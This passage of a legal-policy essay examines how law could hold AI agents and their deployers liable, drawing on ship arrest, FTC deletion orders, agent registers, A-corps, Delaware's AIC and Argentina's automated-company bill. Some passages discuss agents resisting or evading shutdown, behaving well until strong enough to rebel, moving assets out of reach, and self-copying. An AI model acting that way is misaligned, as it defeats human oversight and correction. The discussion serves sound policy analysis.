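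A temporary stop may work better than a permanent one. Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026) summarises law professor Wulf Kaal's article on agents that build up a reputation. Such an agent may do better by accepting a pause than by resisting it, provided that enough of what it wants can wait and that it would lose its reputation if caught resisting. An indefinite pause weakens the incentive to comply and can reverse it. Ship arrest is normally temporary, since the owner can get the ship back by giving security.

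Cowen and Pearson see a similar danger in kill switches. An agent facing permanent shutdown has nothing to lose by fighting it. Repeated shutdowns could also favor the agents best at evading them, which would survive and make more copies, much as bacteria that survive an antibiotic multiply. These predictions concern future agents. The hotel's purchasing agent probably has no concern about being shut down, so for now the threat of a pause would mostly influence the hotel.

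### Suing a robot, a web address and code without an owner

*How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski 2018) begins with the present rule that victims have to sue the robot's owner. American courts once looked to the people behind a company in a similar way. In 1809 the Supreme Court decided whether a company could use the federal courts by asking which states its shareholders came from. By 1844 it was treating a company as a citizen of the state that had created it.

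Michalski thinks robots may go through the same change. He compares them with employees, subsidiaries, children, animals and slaves, and concludes that none of these models fits. He proposes a new kind of jurisdiction, *in robotam*, alongside the existing jurisdiction over persons. This could settle whether a court has power to hear a case against a robot, but a successful claimant still couldn't collect damages from the robot unless it had assets.

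In *Legal Liability for Artificially Intelligent “Robot Lawyers”* (2022), the law graduate Michael Loy argues that courts should take in rem jurisdiction over software that practises law without human supervision. Loy also proposes that bar associations require the software to carry malpractice insurance. The insurance matters more than the form of the lawsuit, because the program itself would be of little use to a client who lost a case through its bad advice.

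The rules on ship arrest may not cover even a valuable machine in plain sight. The Seaeye Leopard was a remotely operated underwater vehicle for inspecting and repairing subsea pipelines. It worked on a tether while a pilot on the main vessel steered it. A claimant had it arrested, but Carey reports in *Can a Remotely-Operated Underwater Vehicle (ROV) Be Arrested?* that the Federal Court of Australia held that it was not a ship under the country's Admiralty Act and set the arrest warrant aside. If a vehicle that works at sea can fail to qualify as a ship, an AI purchasing agent on a server plainly would too. Lawmakers would have to create a new power to arrest AI agents.

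In the United States, a 1999 law against cybersquatting lets a trademark owner sue a domain name itself when the person who registered it is outside the court's jurisdiction or can't be found. The law treats the domain name, though intangible, as located where its registrar or registry is, and the suit is brought there. If the trademark owner wins, the court can cancel the domain name or transfer it to the trademark owner, but it can't award damages in that suit. A domain name is easy to seize because each one is unique and an identifiable organisation controls the register, but AI agents have no such register.

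In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that a sanctions law did not cover code that nobody could control. The code was part of Tornado Cash, a service that mixed cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. The Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had laundered money through it, and six users challenged the sanctions. Part of the service consisted of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, and its developers had given up the power to change or remove them. The law covered only property, and the court held that these contracts were not property because nobody could own them, control them or keep other people from using them.

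The ruling interpreted one sanctions statute, and Congress could write a broader one, but that would not have let anyone switch the contracts off, because computers all over the world kept the blockchain running. Most AI agents are easier to stop because running a large model takes a great deal of computing, which somebody has to supply.

### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have made companies destroy AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without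 their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the models built from them, and could not use such systems for surveillance for five years.

These orders resemble deodands. The company loses a thing connected with the wrong, but the people harmed get no money from the loss. The size of the loss depends on the thing's value, not on the harm. If two models lead to the same number of false accusations, but one cost $50,000 to build and the other $50 million, deletion costs the second company a thousand times as much.

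But the Crown received a deodand's value and the owner often kept the cart, whereas deletion destroys the value. The FTC also acted because it thought the companies had broken the law, while a jury could in theory declare a deodand without finding fault. The FTC's orders were addressed to the companies, which remained open to other claims. A deletion order is therefore additional to a company's liability and does not replace compensation.

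In the 2019 article *Remedies for Robots*, Bryan Casey and the American law professor Mark Lemley discuss shutting down a robot as a kind of death penalty. They also note that a court cannot just tell a robot to behave, because somebody has to turn the order into code. In practice, the court has to give its order to whoever can change or delete the software. The FTC could do this easily because it knew which companies held the models. If Everalbum had published its models, deleting its own copies would have left everyone else's in use.

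### A register in place of a hull

The victim of a collision can find the ship without a register, because the ship is physically in the harbour. AI agents have no hull, so a register would have to serve part of that purpose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that better training is not enough, because training cannot assure the people who deal with an agent that some human will answer for it if a user tells it to break the law.

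The most detailed borrowing from shipping comes from Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she sorts agents into three groups: those that one firm builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests five existing kinds of liability, including negligence and strict liability, on each group. All five fail in the last group because there is nobody to hold liable. Making such an agent a legal person would provide a defendant to name in a lawsuit, but no money, no representative and no way to make the agent stop.

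Rajagopalan instead proposes six layers of rules, drawn from those for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and road haulage. They might apply to the hotel's purchasing agent as follows.

| Layer | Possible rule for the hotel |
|---|---|
| Registration | The hotel enters the agent in a register under the hotel's name |
| Identification | The agent gives its registered number with every order |
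| Verification | The seller's software checks the number against the register |
| Financial responsibility | The hotel shows that it has insurance or a deposit suited to what the agent may do |
| Lifecycle traceability | The register records updates, copies and changes of owner |
| Suspension | An authority can stop the agent from trading |

The layers do not cap what the hotel owes. Rajagopalan aims to put a human back at the end of the chain, so the financial backing would add liability.

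In passages that Cowen and Pearson quote, Rajagopalan calls an agent with no registration a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful", like a ship with no flag. Under this rule, any compliant provider could refuse to serve the agent, and nobody would have to prove that it had done harm.

The registry in *Law at the Speed of AI* also ties every agent to at least one legal person. An agent cannot register without an owner, and the system refuses one that has lost its owner. Software would check each act as it happened against machine-readable terms that can take account of the relevant law. An agent whose authority had been revoked would fail the check. The paper calls this a legal kill switch, but it stops an agent only where other systems require the check.

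In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) prefers to encourage registration by offering benefits. His basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier, the next offers legal protections, and full registration requires a surety bond and an agreed way to resolve disputes. This might suit a hotel that wants suppliers to trust its agent. It would be less effective against a firm with few assets and a dangerous agent, because the firm could keep the agent in the basic tier or not register it at all.

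A register also has to deal with fake and duplicate entries. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard modelled on the domain name system, would tie each identity to a secret key built into a physical device. Anyone who wanted a thousand fake identities would have to buy a thousand devices. Many copies of an agent might still act under one identity, but that matters little if the aim is to find the owner.

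A narrower plan, the draft AI AGENT Act, is before the U.S. Congress. Only agents registered with the FTC could act for users on large online platforms, according to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2026). The FTC would have 180 days to evaluate each agent. Providers would have to certify that they comply with duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). That would help identify the provider of a shopping agent, but none of the bill's four main parts listed by the firm would make the provider set money aside for people like the nursery's owner.

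### Would the dangerous agents register?

The obvious objection to a public register is that the worst agents would not be on it. A fraudster will not register a fraudulent agent, and an agent that has escaped its owner has no one to register it. Cowen and Pearson accept much of this. They list suppliers that ignore the rules, privately owned hardware and stolen credentials as ways around a register, and think it would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

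They propose putting the duty on the businesses an agent needs. An agent cannot run without computing, so the law could forbid suppliers from selling it to unregistered agents. The law could also make anyone who deals with an unregistered agent liable for what the agent does. If a cloud company broke this rule and the agent then destroyed the nursery's plants, the nursery could sue a defendant with money, even if it never found the agent's owner.

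In a reply to their essay, Broughel compares this with the rules that make banks check customers' identities. Criminals get past those rules with false documents and shell companies, but few people want to abolish the rules for that reason. He thinks a register should likewise be judged by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. He also warns about misuse. From 2013, American officials pressed banks to drop lawful businesses that the government disliked, such as payday lenders. A rule for AI agents should therefore target specific conduct openly, through legislation.

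The answer is strongest while a few companies own most of the computing agents rent. It does not cover people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, and this gap may grow. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether models can copy themselves without access to a data centre. Checks by suppliers would not stop copies running on hijacked home computers, whose owners may not know the agent is there.

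For an ordinary business, though, refusal by suppliers could work much like the arrest of a ship. Suppose a court suspends the hotel agent's registration until the hotel gives security for the nursery's £200,000 claim. If the hotel could move the agent to another cloud company, it would have little reason to give security. If every major supplier had to check the register, the hotel would have to give security, go back to ordering by hand, or break the law by running the agent under another name. The hotel would probably give security if it relied heavily on the agent, but if it could easily do without the agent, the nursery might have to pursue the hotel's other assets.

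## Should an AI agent be a company or another kind of legal person?

Even if the law treats the hotel's purchasing agent as a thing, a registrar can suspend it and a trustee can hold money for the people it harms. If the agent were a legal person, it could also own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The £20,000 in its account would then belong to the agent instead of the hotel, so the hotel's creditors could not take it ahead of the agent's own creditors.

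None of this adds money to the account, and a trustee could protect the account just as well. But personhood can also change who owes the debt. If the agent is the buyer, the chemical supplier has a contract with the agent and perhaps none with the hotel. Today the supplier can claim against everything the hotel owns, so it would be worse off unless the law kept the hotel liable too.

### Europe's electronic persons

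In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider ways of paying for harm done by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into the fund. The Parliament also suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" that had to make good any damage they caused.

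More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They thought the idea overrated what robots could do, and said it was possible to trace harm by robots to someone. They argued that no existing kind of personhood fitted robots. A robot with the status of a human being would have human rights. The company and trust models did not fit either, because a company has human beings who represent and direct it, and a trust has a trustee.

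The Parliament changed its position in October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability, it stated that AI systems have no legal personality and called for a law making operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, up to a cap, and requiring them to insure. Victims would have claimed from the operator and its insurer.

### A company that people own and AI runs

The A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation, avoids part of the experts' objection because it has human owners. Arbel and colleagues propose it mainly as a way to identify AI agents. The legal person would be the company, not the AI systems that manage it. Suppose the woman who owns the hotel wants an A-corp to do its purchasing.

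1. She registers the company, discloses that she owns it, and puts in £20,000. If she later sells it, the sale takes effect only when the public register records it.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. Whoever holds this key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
3. The manager gives other agents narrower permissions. One may compare prices but buy nothing, and another may spend up to £100 until the end of the month.
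4. Each order carries a digital certificate. The seller's software checks it against the register and refuses an order that exceeds the agent's authority, much as a shop's card machine refuses a payment over the limit.
5. If an order causes harm, investigators trace its certificate back to the manager's key, the company and the owner.

The technology is already common in browsers, which check websites' certificates, and in office software, which gives employees different permissions. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members can leave decisions to software. DAOs usually run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single body controls, but Arbel and colleagues see no need for one because A-corps are meant to be identifiable and within the state's reach.

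This register would give a seller better information than the notice outside a shop gave a Roman customer. The A-corp could not escape a contract by saying that a junior agent had exceeded its job, because the law would treat every certified act as the company's own. The nursery would also not have to persuade a court that software can be an employee, as it would under present law, but it would still have to show that the order was careless.

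The certificate works less well for harm to strangers. Arbel and colleagues write that without it the A-corp has, in the eyes of the law, "done nothing". The seller of the pool chemicals would demand a certificate, but an agent that breaks into a computer has no reason to show one, so the rule could leave the victim with no company to sue. Arbel and colleagues accept that market pressure will not solve this problem. They want the law eventually to require agents that act in public to register, and to punish businesses that deal with unregistered ones.

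### Would agents guard the company's money?

Arbel and colleagues also want the A-corp to influence the agents themselves. Whatever its goal, an agent needs computing power and usually money. If the A-corp holds these resources, a court can make the agent's goal harder to reach by taking them. An agent capable of planning would therefore avoid causing harm that could make the company lose a lawsuit, even if the agent had no feelings about being sued.

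The same reasoning should make it careful about sharing control. In the paper's example, one copy of Anthropic's Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the company's key. It might let the other copy look up car services to the airport, but would not let it buy tickets. The Istanbul copy could allow more as it learned which goals they shared.

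Some managers will misjudge whom to trust. The paper predicts that these managers' companies will waste their money, become unable to buy computing and disappear, leaving companies whose agents work towards consistent goals. It compares this with competition among ordinary firms.

Competition of this kind does little to help the victims of companies that fail. If the purchasing A-corp destroys £200,000 worth of plants and closes, the nursery loses its debtor, even though the market is rid of a bad company. Survival doesn't prove that a company behaves well either, because one that harms people who cannot trace it keeps its money and may outlast a more careful rival.

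A model trained only to finish each task quickly may spend all of the company's money to do so. Arbel and colleagues suggest training agents inside A-corps, so that the rewards in training match the penalties the company would face. That would make the incentive argument more convincing, but developers would have to simulate lawsuits and bankruptcies in training, including those that come long after the mistake that caused them.

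### The authors' own objections

One objection is that the proposal treats software as if it had human wants and fears. Arbel and colleagues reply that they only need to predict its behaviour. If a system reliably pursues a result, a rule that makes the result harder to reach can change what the system does. This reply is fair, but it leaves open whether any particular system pursues its goals reliably enough for the threat to work.

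Another objection is that an AI system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop obeying, and that an A-corp would help it gather the resources to do so. The paper answers that the system would hold its assets where courts could see and confiscate them. It adds that a lawful way to grow richer would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have reason to resist a rebel. These answers are most persuasive if the system is not yet much stronger than the courts and its rivals. An agent preparing to break away could also move its money out of the A-corp first.

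A third worry is that successful A-corps could come to own much of the economy. One reply is that the profits of automation may otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, keep them out of critical sectors, or limit their size until they had a good record. These measures assume that voters would still control governments after AI-run companies had come to own much of the economy.

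### What would the owner still owe?

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the hotel's owner. They argue that penalising an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nothing, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps before the law required it. They are willing to abandon the rule if it works badly in practice.

They also list exceptions to the limit. A court can "pierce the veil", meaning disregard the company and hold its owner personally liable, if she gave it too little money, mixed its money with her own or used it to hide fraud. She would also be liable for wrongdoing she ordered. Someone who negligently created a harmful AI system could not use the A-corp as a defence either.

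These exceptions preserve much of current negligence law, but perhaps not the part the nursery needs. Today the hotel deploys the agent, so a court can ask whether the hotel supervised it properly. If an A-corp deploys it, the duty to supervise falls mainly on the A-corp, and a shareholder does not ordinarily have to watch a company's daily purchases. The nursery would collect £20,000 from the A-corp. To get the other £180,000, it would have to show that the hotel or its owner did something wrong personally, or persuade a court that £20,000 was too little for a business that orders dangerous chemicals.

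Werbach also borrows limited liability and veil-piercing from company law. Standard registration, recorded on a blockchain, turns an agent into a "legal-governance object" with defined attributes, so the agent needs no company around it. Limited liability is the reward for registering. Werbach expects the resulting information to support an insurance market that could keep the system going without government mandates, whereas the A-corp's designers think mandates will be necessary. The bond in Werbach's highest tier would also suit the nursery better than an A-corp, whose owner decides how much to put in and learns only after an accident whether a court thinks it was enough.

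Delaware, where most American companies incorporate, may test a similar entity. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, an AI agent would direct the AIC's operations, and one person or organisation would be its sole member. The member would have to keep the AIC adequately funded, and would lose limited liability for failing to do so or for using it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law. AICs could operate only within a supervised trial. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the official who would run the plan and the founder of the firm building it wrote the plan together.

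The funding rule could help the nursery a great deal, depending on what counts as adequate funding. £20,000 may be enough if the AIC only has to pay its usual suppliers. But if its funds must cover the accidents its work might cause, the hotel would have to add money or insurance, or risk owing the full £200,000.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina has gone further towards legislation. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a new companies law that would allow "non-human corporations". El Cronista explains that existing law requires a company to have people, either as individuals or as representatives of other organisations.

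The government's draft from that month, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), contains two separate forms. Article 14 covers the automated company, which carries on its ordinary business through AI agents or other autonomous software, without employees. The company must declare this in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm its AI agents cause, but the article requires no insurance or minimum fund.

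Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that human shareholders would be optional. Argentina's draft still requires a shareholder, because it defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business. But that shareholder can be another company, and one single-shareholder company may own another, so a human might appear only several companies up the chain.

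Shareholders risk only what they agreed to contribute, even if the company owes wages or tax. A court may disregard the company if someone used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and the victim need not prove an intention to defraud. Shareholders and controllers who took part in the wrong are also personally liable, depending on how involved they were and what they knew. Roman law was similarly strict with a master who knowingly let his slave do wrong.

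The second form is a DAO, which runs partly or wholly according to rules in software. It must have a human legal representative, who acts for it whenever the law requires a human act, and a promoter, who signs the founding document. Stanciuc correctly says that the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, but this gives victims almost nothing. The promoter owes only the debts incurred in setting up and registering the DAO, such as a lawyer's fee, and is released from them once the DAO is registered and takes them over. If the DAO's agents later ruin a nursery, the promoter doesn't owe the nursery anything for having founded the DAO.

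The representative pays only for harm caused by his own intentional wrongdoing, abuse of his powers, or breach of the law, the charter or his instructions, so he is not a guarantor either.

| Structure | Person or organisation behind it | When that person or organisation may owe more than the company has |
|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Human owners on a public register | The owner was personally at fault, or a court disregards the company |
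| Delaware AIC | One member, human or organisation | The member underfunded it, or used it for fraud or wilful breaches of the law |
| Argentine automated company (May draft) | At least one shareholder, possibly another company | The shareholder took part in the wrong, or a court disregards the company |
| Argentine DAO (May draft) | Identified members, a human representative and a promoter | The representative did wrong, or the promoter incurred set-up debts before registration |

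The government has since retreated on control. In June Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told the Senate that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). But on 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. She said she wanted to prevent a "disaster" for which no one was held responsible (iProfesional, 2026, *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana*).

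The wording was still under discussion. Bullrich spoke of human beings who would be responsible, but also of a board with at least one legal person qualified to control automated systems. If that legal person can be an organisation, a founder could appoint a second company with no money. Even a human board member would not necessarily pay for the company's accidents, because controlling a company and guaranteeing its debts are separate duties.

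iProfesional expected no vote in the full Senate before the second week of September. On 27 September, ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still described the measure as a bill. The title comes from experts who feared it would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity". A competing bill, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but puts "human responsibility" in its name.

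### Milei, Harari and the master key

Milei defended the bill in the *Financial Times*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it a few days later. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the A-corp's three designers, reports Harari's warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. A company can open accounts, buy property and hire lawyers, so an AI system in charge of one would no longer need a human to do these things.

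The three designers think Milei has the right instinct and that Harari's objection can be answered. They argue that AI agents are entering these systems anyway, so the choice is whether they act anonymously or under names and with assets that the law can reach. They want registration, disclosed owners and credentials that the authorities can revoke. They fault Argentina's bill for omitting these, and say that the word "Automatizada" in a company's name labels the company without restraining it.

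That criticism is a little too harsh, because the government's May draft requires a company's charter to identify its founding shareholders, lets anyone read the charter for free, and requires a DAO to be able to identify the holder of each share. But a shareholder may be another company, and the draft provides no certificate linking an agent's act to the company it works for. If an unidentified agent ordered the pool chemicals, the nursery could look up every automated company in Argentina and still not know which one to sue.

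Registration addresses the part of Harari's objection that concerns hidden actors, but it does less to limit power that companies exercise openly. A registered company with a perfect record can still lobby, buy its competitors and put its interests ahead of the public's. Revoking its credentials would be lawful only if it had broken a rule, and it might already have influenced the rules. Limits on what AI-run companies may own or do in politics would address this problem more directly than a register.

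### American states that rule out AI personhood

Several American states have taken the opposite course. In 2022 Idaho passed a law against granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or features of the environment. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its general legal definition of a person. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

These laws prevent a court from treating the hotel's agent as the debtor in place of the hotel. They don't create a claim against the hotel or provide any money.

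Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes further by addressing liability. In its original form, it would make owners or users responsible for harm their AI systems cause and leave developers liable for defective products. It would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or officers.

A ban on AI personhood does not necessarily prevent an A-corp, because the legal person is the company, not the software that runs it. Ohio's rule on directors and officers would be a more serious obstacle. American states usually recognise companies formed elsewhere, so a Utah court might have to decide whether a Delaware AIC is an ordinary out-of-state company or AI personhood under another name. Having a human or corporate member would give the AIC a good argument for recognition.

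### Nobody to question

The open letter's point about companies applies to all of these plans. Companies and other organisations have always acted through humans. A court can question a director under oath, jail a director who defies its orders, or put someone else in charge. Delaware's general company law still requires directors to be human, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge.

Replacing an AI manager could be easier than replacing a human one. If the register can cancel the manager's key and issue a new one, a court could put a receiver in control within minutes, without waiting for a director to hand over passwords. This works only for assets held by banks and suppliers that check the register.

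Questioning the manager is harder. The certificates would show which agent ordered the pool chemicals and who had authorised it, often more reliably than a human witness's memory. But like today's logs, they might not show why the agent chose that delivery date. The agent's own explanation might be wrong, and the threat of punishment for perjury would have little effect on it.

A court can summon the human owner of an A-corp or the human representative of an Argentine DAO, but the owner may never have seen the order, and the representative may know little about the DAO's software. Summoning them is useful only if the law also requires them to keep the agent's records, understand its instructions and be able to stop it.

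## Would an agent's own fund weaken the incentives of developers and deployers?

Someone who puts £20,000 into an A-corp can usually lose no more than that, however much harm its agents do. This limits what victims can recover. It also affects how much the owner spends on safety and whether they use the agent at all, because they make both decisions knowing their loss is capped.

### The judgment-proof problem

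*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) argues that liability gives people too little reason to be careful when the harm they may cause exceeds what they can lose. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. An agent's fund creates the same problem for a rich owner if the law lets victims claim only against the fund.

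Suppose a distributor lets an AI agent schedule its chemical deliveries. Each year there is a 4% chance that a badly planned delivery starts a fire and causes £10 million of damage. For £100,000 a year, the distributor could pay someone to check every dangerous delivery, which would cut the chance to 1%. The checks would prevent an average of £300,000 of damage a year, so they are well worth their cost.

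If the distributor is strictly liable and can pay in full, the check reduces its expected payments from £400,000 a year to £100,000. The distributor saves £300,000 by spending £100,000, so it pays for the check. If victims can claim only against a £2 million fund, the check reduces expected payments from £80,000 to £20,000. The distributor would spend £100,000 to save £60,000, so it skips the check.

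The fund restores the incentive only if 3% of it exceeds £100,000, so it must hold more than about £3.33 million. That is only a third of the possible damage, so a fund large enough to make a firm careful could still leave most of the victims' losses uncompensated.

A fund of that size may also lead the distributor to use the agent too much. With a £4 million fund, the distributor would pay £100,000 for the check and expect to pay £40,000 a year in damages, or £140,000 in total. But the remaining risk of fire costs £100,000 a year on average, so the full cost is £200,000. If the agent saves £160,000 a year compared with a human scheduler who never causes fires, the distributor will use it, even though society as a whole would be better off if it didn't.

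People who cannot pay for all the harm they cause also have less reason to insure. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that someone else would otherwise bear.

### What changes if the deployer stays liable for fault?

The result changes if the fund pays without proof of fault and the distributor also remains liable, without limit, for its own carelessness. The figures below include the cost of the check and assume that the distributor can pay £10 million, and that a court would find it careless if it had skipped the check and not otherwise.

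| Rule | Yearly cost without the check | Yearly cost with the check | Does the distributor pay for the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all harm | £400,000 | £200,000 | Yes |
| £2 million fund only | £80,000 | £120,000 | No |
| Liability for fault only | £400,000 | £100,000 | Yes |
| £2 million fund plus liability for fault | £400,000 | £120,000 | Yes |

Victims of an AI agent may struggle to prove fault. Under fault liability alone, the distributor pays for the check only if it expects victims to prove their case more than one time in four. Adding the £2 million fund lowers that threshold to one in eight, because the distributor loses £2 million in every fire, whatever the victims can prove. So adding a fund to fault liability can make a solvent deployer more careful.

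The fund can weaken a poorer distributor's incentive to take care. Liability for fault gives a strong incentive because a careful firm escapes it entirely, which is why Shavell finds the judgment-proof problem milder under a fault rule than under strict liability. A distributor with only £2.8 million would pay £100,000 a year for the check, because skipping it brings a 4% chance of losing everything, an average loss of £112,000 a year. If £2 million sits in a fund that pays without proof of fault, the distributor can lose that money even when it is careful. Its average yearly cost with the check rises to £120,000, more than the £112,000 it would lose without it, so it skips the check. In this example the problem affects only firms with between £2.5 million and £3 million, but it shows that keeping the owner liable does not guarantee good incentives if the owner has little to lose.

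### One business, many small companies

An owner can also limit what it stands to lose from any one agent's accident by splitting its business into separate companies. Suppose the distributor has £10 million and runs ten scheduling agents, each with the same risk of fire and each needing its own £100,000 check. As a single strictly liable company, it would pay for all ten checks. Now suppose it keeps the same trucks, agents and customers but puts each agent in a separate company with £1 million. A check then saves each company only £30,000 a year, so none of them pays for one. Expected damage rises from £1 million a year to £4 million, of which victims bear £3.6 million.

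New York taxi owners did this with their fleets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (Fuld, 1966), John Walkovszky claimed that a negligently driven cab had run him down and severely injured him. The cab belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company owned two cabs and apparently carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance on each cab. According to Walkovszky, the ten companies shared finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

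New York's highest court held, by five votes to two, that these facts did not make Carlton personally liable. Fuld pointed out that thousands of drivers each owned a single cab through a company and carried the same minimum insurance. He reasoned that if this was lawful for one cab, it was not fraud for someone who owned twenty, and that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low. Walkovszky could still try to hold all ten companies liable as one business, or amend his complaint to allege that Carlton was really trading on his own account and moving money in and out of the companies as it suited him.

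Keating, dissenting in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, thought the owners had deliberately given the companies too little capital and kept draining their income, in a business that was bound to injure people. Apparently the cabs were mortgaged and creditors could not seize the valuable taxi licences.

An earlier case, *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (New York Supreme Court, 1958), shows how such an arrangement affects a settlement. The owners had divided 300 cabs among 150 companies with the same officers, mechanics and bookkeepers. Their claims adjusters told the judge they could offer an injured person no more than $3,500. Clear Service's bond paid at most $5,000 for an injury to one person, and the company owned only two cabs, worth $2,300 each.

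An owner can divide a business among AI agents even more easily than among cabs, because adding an agent doesn't require buying another vehicle. A rule that sets a minimum fund for each agent, regardless of who owns the others, would encourage owners to divide their businesses this way.

### Do firms really behave this way?

The best evidence comes from pollution law. American law can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for those on the national priority list. Before 1998, some federal courts also made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent had been able to control the subsidiary. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court limited this to parents that had operated the plant themselves.

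The ruling changed the law in some parts of the country and left it much the same in others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference to measure the effect of protecting parent companies. The data covered 6,953 parents, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

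Over the next five years, toxic releases to the ground rose by about 5–9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. Those plants also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution did not come from extra production. It was concentrated in subsidiaries that were closer to insolvency, as we would expect from Shavell's argument.

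An increase of 5–9% is modest. The plants still had to obey environmental rules, and their parent companies could still lose whatever they had invested in them. The study suggests that limited liability weakens care somewhat, and more so in firms that may fail before they have to pay for harm.

A 2001 Texas law made the reverse change by requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental records improved substantially and that most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better records. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums partly on a driller's safety history. Violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, which already had more to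 lose. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the market.

Firms can also sell a liability to somebody less able to pay it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells often change hands, and that low-earning wells are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. The new owners produce about as much from them, but are less likely to seal them at the end of their lives. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The owner of an ageing AI agent with a record of mistakes could likewise sell it to a firm with few assets.

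A study of chemical companies reports a much larger number, but it is harder to interpret. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, one more layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with a 39% increase in the degree of toxic emissions. Companies may have added layers to shield themselves from their dirtiest plants, or the extra layers may have made managers less careful. Either would be bad for victims, but the layers would have caused pollution only in the second case.

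### The case for a fund

The distributor in the first example could pay £10 million, so a £2 million cap took away most of its incentive. Many deployers will have much less money. For a firm with only £50,000, a £4 million fund multiplies the amount at risk by eighty, even if victims can claim nothing beyond the fund. The firm would now pay for the check, and victims of a fire would get £4 million instead of £50,000. A cap does the most damage when it protects firms that could have paid more, including the largest AI developers.

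Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from those whom nobody can find. Money that an independent holder already controls helps with both problems. If the distributor's owner dies, moves abroad or dissolves the company before a court gives judgment, the fund is still there. An owner who expects to disappear would also have to treat the fund as money at risk, whereas they could ignore a judgment that nobody will enforce.

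A fund that pays without proof of fault also has an advantage when evidence is poor. If victims could never prove that the distributor was careless, unlimited liability for fault would give the distributor no reason to pay for the check. A £4 million fund would give it a reason even if the fund replaced all other liability, which is a reasonable argument for a substitute fund.

They can also point to the cost of lawsuits. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) cites an American survey in which victims received 42% of what defendants paid, and the rest went to lawyers and others. A fund with a simple test for payment should give victims a larger share.

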